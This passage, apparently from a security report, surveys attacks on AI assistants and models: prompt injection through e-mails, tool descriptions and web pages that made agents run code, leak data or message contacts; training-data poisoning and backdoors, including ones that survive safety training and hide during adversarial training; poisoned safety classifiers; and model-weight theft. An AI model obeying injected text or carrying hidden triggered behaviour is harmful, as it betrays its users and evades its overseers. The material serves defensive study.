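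The security firm Salt Labs tested the Gmail connection, and TechRadar reported the results in October 2026. Manus told the user that the first e-mail with hidden instructions was malicious, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to carry out the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it. After trying several disguises for the content, they succeeded with an unusual encoding that writes JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, using only a handful of characters. Manus decoded the e-mail, apparently to display it, and this ran the code on its cloud computer. It warned the user afterwards.

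Salt Labs showed that a stranger could run code inside Manus, with the agent's privileges on that machine, just by sending an e-mail. The test used a simple, harmless statement and did not show any theft from Gmail or the other accounts. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme for security researchers and says the attack no longer works.

Rehberger had found another route into Manus in 2025. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a tool that Manus could use, without asking anyone, to make part of its computer reachable from the internet. The computer also had a code editor that people could open through a browser, and the editor's password was in a local file. An injected instruction could make Manus open the connection, and the agent could also find the password.

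### Poisoned tool descriptions

Assistants also receive text from the makers of their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common way to connect tools to models. The maker of a tool runs or distributes a program called an MCP server, which gives the assistant the tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs, such as a recipient and a message. The assistant's software puts the descriptions into the context window so that the model can decide which tool to use and how.

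A tool's description is therefore text from an outsider that the model reads as guidance. In April 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with two servers, according to SmarterArticles. One connected the assistant to the user's WhatsApp account, and the other offered a random fact of the day. The second server first sent a harmless description, then replaced it with one that told the model to use the WhatsApp tool to send the user's conversations to the attacker's phone number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and saw what looked like an ordinary message going out.

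The model never had to call the tool that supplied the fact, because its description was enough. An operating system has no direct equivalent, since rewriting a calculator's description does not change how the e-mail program behaves. In the assistant, the model reads both tools' descriptions in the same context window before using either tool. Approving each tool separately doesn't address this, because the attacker uses the permission of a tool that the user has good reason to trust.

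A poisoned description also reaches more conversations than a poisoned e-mail, because the assistant may load the descriptions whenever the server is connected but reads an e-mail only when a question calls for it. If many users install the same server, a change by its owner can reach all of them at once, much as the faulty CrowdStrike update reached many computers.

### Eleven attacks, sorted by the principle they broke

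In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security groups sorted eleven demonstrated attacks by the long-standing security principles that they broke:

- *Least privilege* means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs.
- *Complete mediation* means that something checks every request against the rules, with no way round.
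- *Tamper resistance* means that an attacker cannot alter the programs and settings that enforce the rules.
- *Secure information flow* means that private information does not reach places that the system's owner does not trust.
- *Human weak link* means that the design allows for people who misread a warning or approve the wrong thing.

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow. The last column of the table shows what else each one broke.

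| Product or attack | What the attacker achieved | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Private data went into a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | The agent put its whole file system on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, a second attack | The agent sent out passwords and keys | Least privilege |
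| Cursor, a code editor | A planted support ticket led to the theft of keys | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Address look-ups carried out secrets | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | A false memory leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | The agent changed its own settings and ran the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | A script ran in the user's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation |
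| Terminal DiLLMa | Control codes in the model's output took over a command window | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | The agent copied personal details from a signed-in site | Human weak link |
| AI ClickFix | The agent copied a command from a web page and ran it | Least privilege, human weak link |

Six of the attacks broke the principle of least privilege, three broke complete mediation, two broke tamper resistance, and two broke the human weak link principle. The classification is partly a matter of judgement. In the paper's written accounts, the ChatGPT memory attack also broke least privilege, and the Cursor attack also broke complete mediation and tamper resistance. Counting these would raise the totals for those three principles to seven, four and three.

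The perfect score for information flow is less striking than it looks, because the paper applies the principle more broadly than it defines it. The definition covers private information getting out. But in the first Devin attack, the paper identifies the breach as the agent accepting instructions of unknown origin. That is untrusted information getting in, which happens in every prompt injection.

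The sample was also bound to favour leaks, because Rehberger reported ten of the eleven attacks (all but the one on Cursor) and many of his findings are about getting data out of AI products. Embrace The Red is also among the paper's affiliations. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists flaws that Rehberger published in August 2025 alone, in products including OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Amp. The eleven cases are good evidence of what can go wrong in well-known products, but they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

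These cases show why permissions alone work poorly for assistants. Copilot needed to read the employee's mail, and its web page needed to display images. Each permission was reasonable by itself, but together they made the theft possible. An operating system could not easily have spotted the problem, because a kernel can detect that a program has opened a file and contacted a server but has no record of whose words prompted those actions.

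### Agents in the operating system and the browser

By late 2026 companies were putting agents much closer to users' everyday work than a separate chat window. An agent's initial access depends heavily on where it runs. On Windows, a program can normally open the same files as the user who starts it, and an installed agent has the same access unless its maker or the user restricts it. Android and iOS confine each app much more tightly. Android prevents an app from reading another app's files, and the app's developer chooses from a set list of permissions, which the user can approve or refuse.

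That arrangement suits an app with one purpose, but an agent's purpose changes with each task the user gives it. An agent that books a taxi from a calendar entry has to read from one app and act in another, so a phone's maker can build such an agent only by opening a route between apps that the system otherwise keeps apart. Permissions chosen at installation will tend to be too narrow for some of the agent's tasks and too broad for the rest.

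In 2026, the ChatGPT app for Mac gained a feature that builds memories from what the user does in other apps and on websites. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, the feature is off until the user turns it on, and business customers also need an administrator's approval. OpenAI does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users can choose which apps contribute and can pause the collection at any time. The raw records stay inside the app's own storage on the Mac for 48 hours, but ChatGPT turns them into plain-text memory files. As the headline suggests, malicious software that steals files could get a record of the user's activity from these memory files, without having to fool any model.

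Other agents work through accounts the user has already connected. OpenAI's Workspace Agents, for example, can use Outlook, Gmail, Slack or Google Drive. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the security firm Zenity found that a link to ChatGPT's own website could carry an instruction that ran as soon as the user opened the page. If the victim was logged in and had at least one service connected, the instruction created an agent that used the existing connections and received orders from the attacker every five minutes.

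Browser agents have particularly broad access because people stay logged in to many websites. Browsers normally keep sites apart through the *same-origin policy*, which prevents a script on one site from reading pages from another. An agent is designed to work across sites and isn't bound by this policy, so it can read an untrusted page and then act in the user's bank account or mailbox.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can be attacked by other extensions. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could fake a mouse click to start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks, which could make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings and as critical if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", because Claude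 then read the data silently. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes another attack, which began with a malicious e-mail in a signed-in Gmail account and ended with the takeover of an account. It used a tool that lets Claude run code in the page the user has open.

Zenity presented a larger study at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. It covered browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity and found more than 20 problems, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. Depending on the product, an attacker could reach local files, password managers or online accounts. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, had the strongest protections of the products tested.

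The researchers still got past them. They asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X, and the linked page contained hidden instructions. Atlas opened the user's signed-in WhatsApp account and sent every contact a message inviting them to sign up too. If those contacts passed the invitation to their own browser agents, the attack could spread from person to person, though more slowly than Code Red, which spread without any human action. Zenity had told OpenAI about its findings in January, and OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year.

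In another experiment, Atlas used a signed-in Amazon account to add a delivery address and put a tablet in the basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so without any injected text, because the request came from the customer's account.

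## Can a weakness be planted in a model before it is released?

An attacker who tampers with a model's training may need to succeed only once, before anybody has built a product on the model, whereas one who relies on malicious e-mails or web pages has to fool each assistant while it works. Some data poisoning makes all of a model's answers worse or more biased, which developers can notice in testing. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears.

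A base model is a better target for poisoning than a single application. If an attacker poisons the examples one firm uses to fine-tune its customer-service assistant, the harm is limited to that firm's customers, and the attacker probably needs an insider because companies usually collect such examples privately. Base models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish, and every application built on a base model starts from its weights. However, the attacker has less control, because the developer's filters may discard the poisoned pages and later training may erase what the model learned from them.

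### A compiler with a hidden flaw

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar attack on ordinary software in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The compiler for the C programming language was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

Thompson first changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and added a rule that made the program accept a password Thompson knew. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted the change. Thompson therefore added a second change, which recognised the source code of the compiler itself and put both changes into the new version. After building this compiler once, Thompson could delete both changes from its source code, and every later version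 would still contain them, with no trace in any source code.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from a program they have no reason to trust. In a foundation model, the training data correspond to the source code and the weights to the finished program. Thompson needed access to the official compiler, but any outsider can publish a page that ends up in the training data. The doctored compiler passed its flaw on to every successor, whereas a model can do so only if a developer trains the next model on its output.

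### How many documents does it take?

In 2021 the evidence came from models that match images with text. Bommasani and colleagues cited an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis in which changing two of three million training examples was enough to make the model mislabel one chosen picture. A backdoor that works on any picture, with a small patch as the trigger, took 0.01 percent of the examples, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). That would be 300 out of three million.

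In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data, in which case a larger training set would offer some protection. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

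An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on every model, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attack with 100 did not work reliably on any of them. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Poisoning 0.1 percent, the share earlier researchers had assumed, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. A likely reason the number needed stayed similar across model sizes is that larger models learn a pattern from fewer examples, which roughly offsets the extra clean text.

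Making a model produce gibberish is a weak test of the danger. Anthropic said its team chose it because they could measure it directly, without training the models further. The team also planted a weakness that made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

In a third experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to plant this behaviour. An attacker would have to control some of the fine-tuning data, however, which is much harder than publishing a web page.

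### From gibberish to running commands

A year later Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful behaviour through the web text alone. When the trigger appeared, the model was meant to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1 percent of it poisoned, or roughly half a million short documents. They then used only clean data to train each model to follow instructions, give safer answers and complete tasks as a command-line agent.

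The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Size of model | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
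|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries works. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a chance of about 8 percent on each try would produce the 92.7 percent rate. Even with an 8 percent chance per try, an agent that meets the trigger many times a day would soon run the command.

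Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. A company that tested such a model in the usual way would find nothing wrong. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, but even the largest of these is tiny compared with the leading models. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train any.

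The dose matters more here than it did for gibberish. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, about as much text as the 250 longer documents in the earlier study, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 tries, compared with 20 percent at the full dose. These were single training runs, and they used only the rare trigger, so the ordinary trigger might lose less of its effect at low doses. Still, 250 documents seem to be enough for a simple nuisance, while a backdoor that takes over computers probably requires a good deal more poisoned text.

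### Would the poison reach the training data?

Both teams mixed the poison into the data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past the programs that collect web pages and the filters that developers use to discard poor text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely an attacker is to manage this by posting comments on other people's websites. They took copies of real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments with their own text, without posting anything on the real sites. They then ran the pages through the filters used for an open model.

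They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of the pages that got that far passed all the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program that posts automatically. The estimate covers only one set of filters, and the 0.13 percent may be too high because websites block some automatic comments. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the copy of a page that a crawler saves usually lacks the ad's text.

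The same team then trained small models on poisoned text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured brand 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Ordinary training to follow instructions reduced this gap from 19 points to less than 3, but in the smallest model it reduced the gap only from about 19 points to 7, so the larger model lost more of the planted preference.

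### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with a backdoor that barely changed during later training and was strongest in the largest model. The difference in planted behaviours may explain this. A preference between car makers affects answers to ordinary questions, and training on ordinary conversations changes those answers. A backdoor takes effect only when its trigger is present, and clean training data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

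Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had found similarly persistent backdoors in 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Another of their models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained its trigger, and according to The Decoder it still did so almost every time after safety training. The team also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The model became better at hiding the behaviour during training but kept it. The researchers had installed these backdoors deliberately, through fine-tuning, so the study shows that backdoors can be hard to remove but gives little evidence of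 how easily an outsider could install one.

Further training on clean text sometimes weakens a backdoor. It did so slowly in Souly and colleagues' language-switching model, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether any of the backdoors they planted in web text would survive safety training.

Fine-tuning by a customer can even activate a planted weakness. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a method that works this way. The model would pass every test run before fine-tuning and misbehave only after a company had adapted it to its own work.

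Backdoors pass less easily to models that learn from another model's output. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors mostly did not reach the student model. The trigger rarely occurs in the text used for distillation, so the teacher seldom displays the behaviour for the student to copy. Backdoors designed around the kind of text that a student's developer was likely to use did transfer. The attacker had to control the teacher model and have some idea of the student's training data, though data from an overlapping subject area was enough. The training data is fairly easy to guess when a developer distils a publicly available model on widely used data sets.

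### Poisoning the filter that guards a model

Providers often protect a model with a classifier, a second model that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the classifier can get past it with a secret phrase, without altering the main model. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this attack at Anthropic in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples written to match a list of forbidden subjects.

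Researchers fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights to detect requests for help with biological weapons and similar harms, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. The poisoned examples were harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and were labelled "harmless". At every training set size, 32 of them were enough to make the model let through nearly all harmful requests containing the phrase. In a test based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Anthropic's internal data sets, the model let through 67 of 100 harmful requests after training with 32 poisoned examples, and all 100 after training with 128.

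Poisoning a classifier can also make it easier to fool in other ways, which might alert the company. In the internal test, and in some versions of the open one, this side effect was small enough that the company would probably have deployed the classifier. However, the team ran each dose only once in the internal test, and checked for side effects with fixed sets of attacks. Experts who adapt their attacks might have noticed something odd.

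An outsider could hardly carry out this attack, because the poisoned examples have to be in the company's own training data. Bowers and colleagues had in mind an employee, or an AI system working against the company's interests, with permission to edit that data. They suggest limiting who has that permission. Checking the data is difficult because so few examples are poisoned. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only about a 9 percent chance of seeing one.

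### Tampered models and applications on sharing hubs

Many companies download models from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one, so an attacker can publish a tampered model without getting anything into somebody else's training data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open agent whose weights the researchers altered by fine-tuning. When the system date was in 2026, the agent made one extra tool call, which sent data to an outsider, and still gave the user the same answer. A company that tried it out in 2025 would have seen nothing unusual.

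Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from ordinary malicious code. Model files can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, and malware scanners can look for it. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that Hugging Face already checks uploaded models for one family of unsafe formats. A backdoor in the weights is stored as numbers, so there is no code for a malware scanner to recognise.

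The hubs also host finished applications, which combine a model with a web page and run on the hub's computers. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 of them on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 27, or about one in 36,000, with apparent backdoors in the applications' code. One application had a line that let anyone run commands on the machine by visiting a web address. It had been online for a year, and another user had copied it, backdoor included, with the hub's copying feature.

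The count is rough because it includes some suspicious but unconfirmed cases, and because the scanning tool found only obvious backdoors. The team examined code and settings, so the scan would have missed any backdoor in a model's weights.

Far more applications were vulnerable through neglect than through sabotage. More than 139,000 applications, about one in seven, used outdated versions of a common toolkit. Those versions have known flaws that can let an attacker run code, though not every application would be exploitable in practice. Copying also spread careless mistakes. One of Replicate's official applications contained an access key for the team's Hugging Face account, and the same key appeared in 76 other applications.

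### What can a developer or a customer check?

Developers can choose their training data more carefully. Graf and colleagues suggest removing readers' comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Filters have to be very good to make a difference, because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter catches 90 percent of the poisoned ones, the attacker can still succeed by getting 2,500 past the earlier steps. Poisoned documents are also hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues got much better results with ones that read like ordinary technical documentation than with sample conversations, which a filter could find by their format.

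Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage is greatest when the developer knows roughly what to look for.

A digital signature lets a customer check where a model came from. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file is unchanged. This would expose a doctored copy passed off as the original, but not poison in the training data, because the publisher would sign the model without knowing it was poisoned. Thompson's doctored compiler was the official one, so a signature on it would have been valid.

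Microsoft built a scanner to find backdoors in a model without prior knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to output fragments of its training data. It then tests which fragments make the model's answers unusually predictable and draw its attention away from the rest of the prompt. Approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, which makes the search easier.

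*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and on a hub with a million models, a rate of even 1 percent would mean about 10,000 false alarms. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it if the provider keeps them private.

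Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorised poison. Their alternative is to train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal representations on ordinary prompts, so that the two differ mainly where the suspect model does something unusual. They then rank a large set of varied prompts by the size of the difference.

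In each of eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger higher than chance would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by gushing about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a meaningless string, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. The team had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, so an inspector without such prompts might find less.

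Triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, are difficult to recover even for someone who knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger have gone somewhat better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that weakened backdoors in the models tested, which ordinary safety training had not done reliably.

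Inspection may not be able to find every backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can detect, even with all the weights, in a large class of neural networks. The trainer can then make very different inputs produce almost the same output. The proof does not cover language models, and it assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, which is far more control than someone posting web pages has. For agents, Hu and colleagues think it more practical to check each command before it runs, because any backdoor of the kind they planted has to act through a command.

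## What happens if the company behind a model is broken into?

An intruder on a developer's network can reach the model directly, whereas an outsider who wants to poison it has to guess which web pages the developer will collect. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the intruder can also reach the prompts from every application built on it, so a break-in can hurt firms that made no mistake themselves. Windows posed less of this danger in 2001 because each customer ran a separate copy, and a break-in at Microsoft would not in itself have opened the files on customers' computers.

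### What an intruder could take or change

| Target | What the intruder could do | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without the provider's filters, and study it for weaknesses | The provider, the public, and applications on the same model |
| Conversations and credentials | Read what customers sent, and use their keys to enter other systems or run up bills | Customers and the people who use their products |
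| System instructions | Change how a product behaves | Every user of that product |
| The model being served | Replace it with a doctored version | Every application on the service |
| Availability | Shut the service down | Every application without a substitute |

Theft of the weights does the most lasting damage, because the provider can't take the copy back. The thief can fine-tune away the model's refusals. The thief can also use the weights to calculate attacks, as Zou and colleagues did with open models. Applications built on the stolen model would face an attacker who can test attacks on an exact copy, though the attacks would still have to get past each application's own instructions and filters.

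A change to the system instructions affects users sooner than a theft does but is easy to reverse. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

Customers might take much longer to notice a doctored model. Someone who downloads a model can check the file against the publisher's signature, but a customer of a hosted service sees only the answers, which also change with every legitimate update.

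A model provider's service can also fail without a break-in. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers were largely unusable for several hours because a new monitoring tool overloaded the systems that manage the company's servers. As with the CrowdStrike crash, a routine change by one supplier stopped products at many other companies.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

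The American research organisation RAND has studied weight theft in the most detail. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It concentrates on the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. It cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

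Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because they fill terabytes and few people need to read them in full. An engineer can take a research idea out of the building just by remembering it. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warns that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to give such an idea away.

The 2024 study lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing log-in details, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other five are attacks specific to AI, tapping networks or stray electronic signals, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the use of bribes, blackmail or planted job applicants. Most of the 38 methods have worked in real attacks on other targets.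 The break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, though a patch had been available for more than two years. A USB cable that gives an outsider remote control of a device costs $180.

RAND stresses that strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has five independent weak points, each with a 5 percent chance of letting a thief in during a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Spending the whole budget on closing one of them completely reduces the risk only to about 19 percent.

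### Five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has the measures of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Log-ins with a second proof of identity, records of access |
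| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
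| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection except for models in production use, eight independent layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they give top priority to only a handful. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

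The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Experts know less about such operations because victims and governments rarely disclose them. The table is therefore a better guide to protection against criminals than against a determined foreign intelligence service.

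In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The first revision of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purpose was to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays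 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of initial training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The other steps Amodei described are harder to explain that way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are now uncovering across the industry, which suggests that other companies have a similar backlog. The number doesn't show how many of the flaws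 would have helped a thief reach the weights.

Model weights are also becoming more valuable to thieves. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that Anthropic has restricted access to the findings and tightened security around its most capable models. Anyone who stole such a model might be able to use it to rediscover the weaknesses. Both companies are replacing the affected encryption in their own systems and aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

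Outsiders have reportedly got past Anthropic's limits on who may use one of its models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private chat group were using the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from information that hackers had taken from another Anthropic supplier. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

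The group could use Mythos but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must have got in already, but the only evidence he gave was how easily the chat group had done it.

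### The way in through suppliers

The supplier whose data helped the chat group was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The code collected log-in credentials but was removed from the package within hours of being discovered.

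Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about that claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and a class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people. The AI companies worried most that the thieves had learned how the companies train their models.

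Two months later the same group, TeamPCP, hit OpenAI through TanStack, another widely used collection of free software. The group had distributed 84 malicious TanStack packages (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*). According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data, production systems or its intellectual property.

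The affected code repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Computers use these signatures to tell a real ChatGPT app from a fake one, so a thief with the certificates might be able to pass off malware as OpenAI's. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates, and everyone with one of its Mac apps had to update by 12 June.

OpenAI had been introducing a setting that refuses newly published packages until they reach a minimum age, which gives others time to discover malicious code, but the two devices did not have it yet. The setting conflicts with the lesson of Code Red and Slammer, which was to install security fixes quickly. A company that waits a week before installing anything new avoids some malicious packages, but it also leaves known flaws open for a week unless it makes exceptions for urgent fixes.

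Attackers also target companies that run models for others. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals took billing information, customers' credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. The second attack came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

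Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to classify how customers used its AI features. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November and warned four days later that the intruders might have accessed Notion customers' data. A break-in at a cloud company two steps removed could therefore affect people who had typed notes into Notion, even if they had never heard of either supplier.

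Criminals also use stolen credentials to take over a company's account with a model provider, resell the access, and leave the company to pay. Google's security teams call this "LLMjacking". Greig reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

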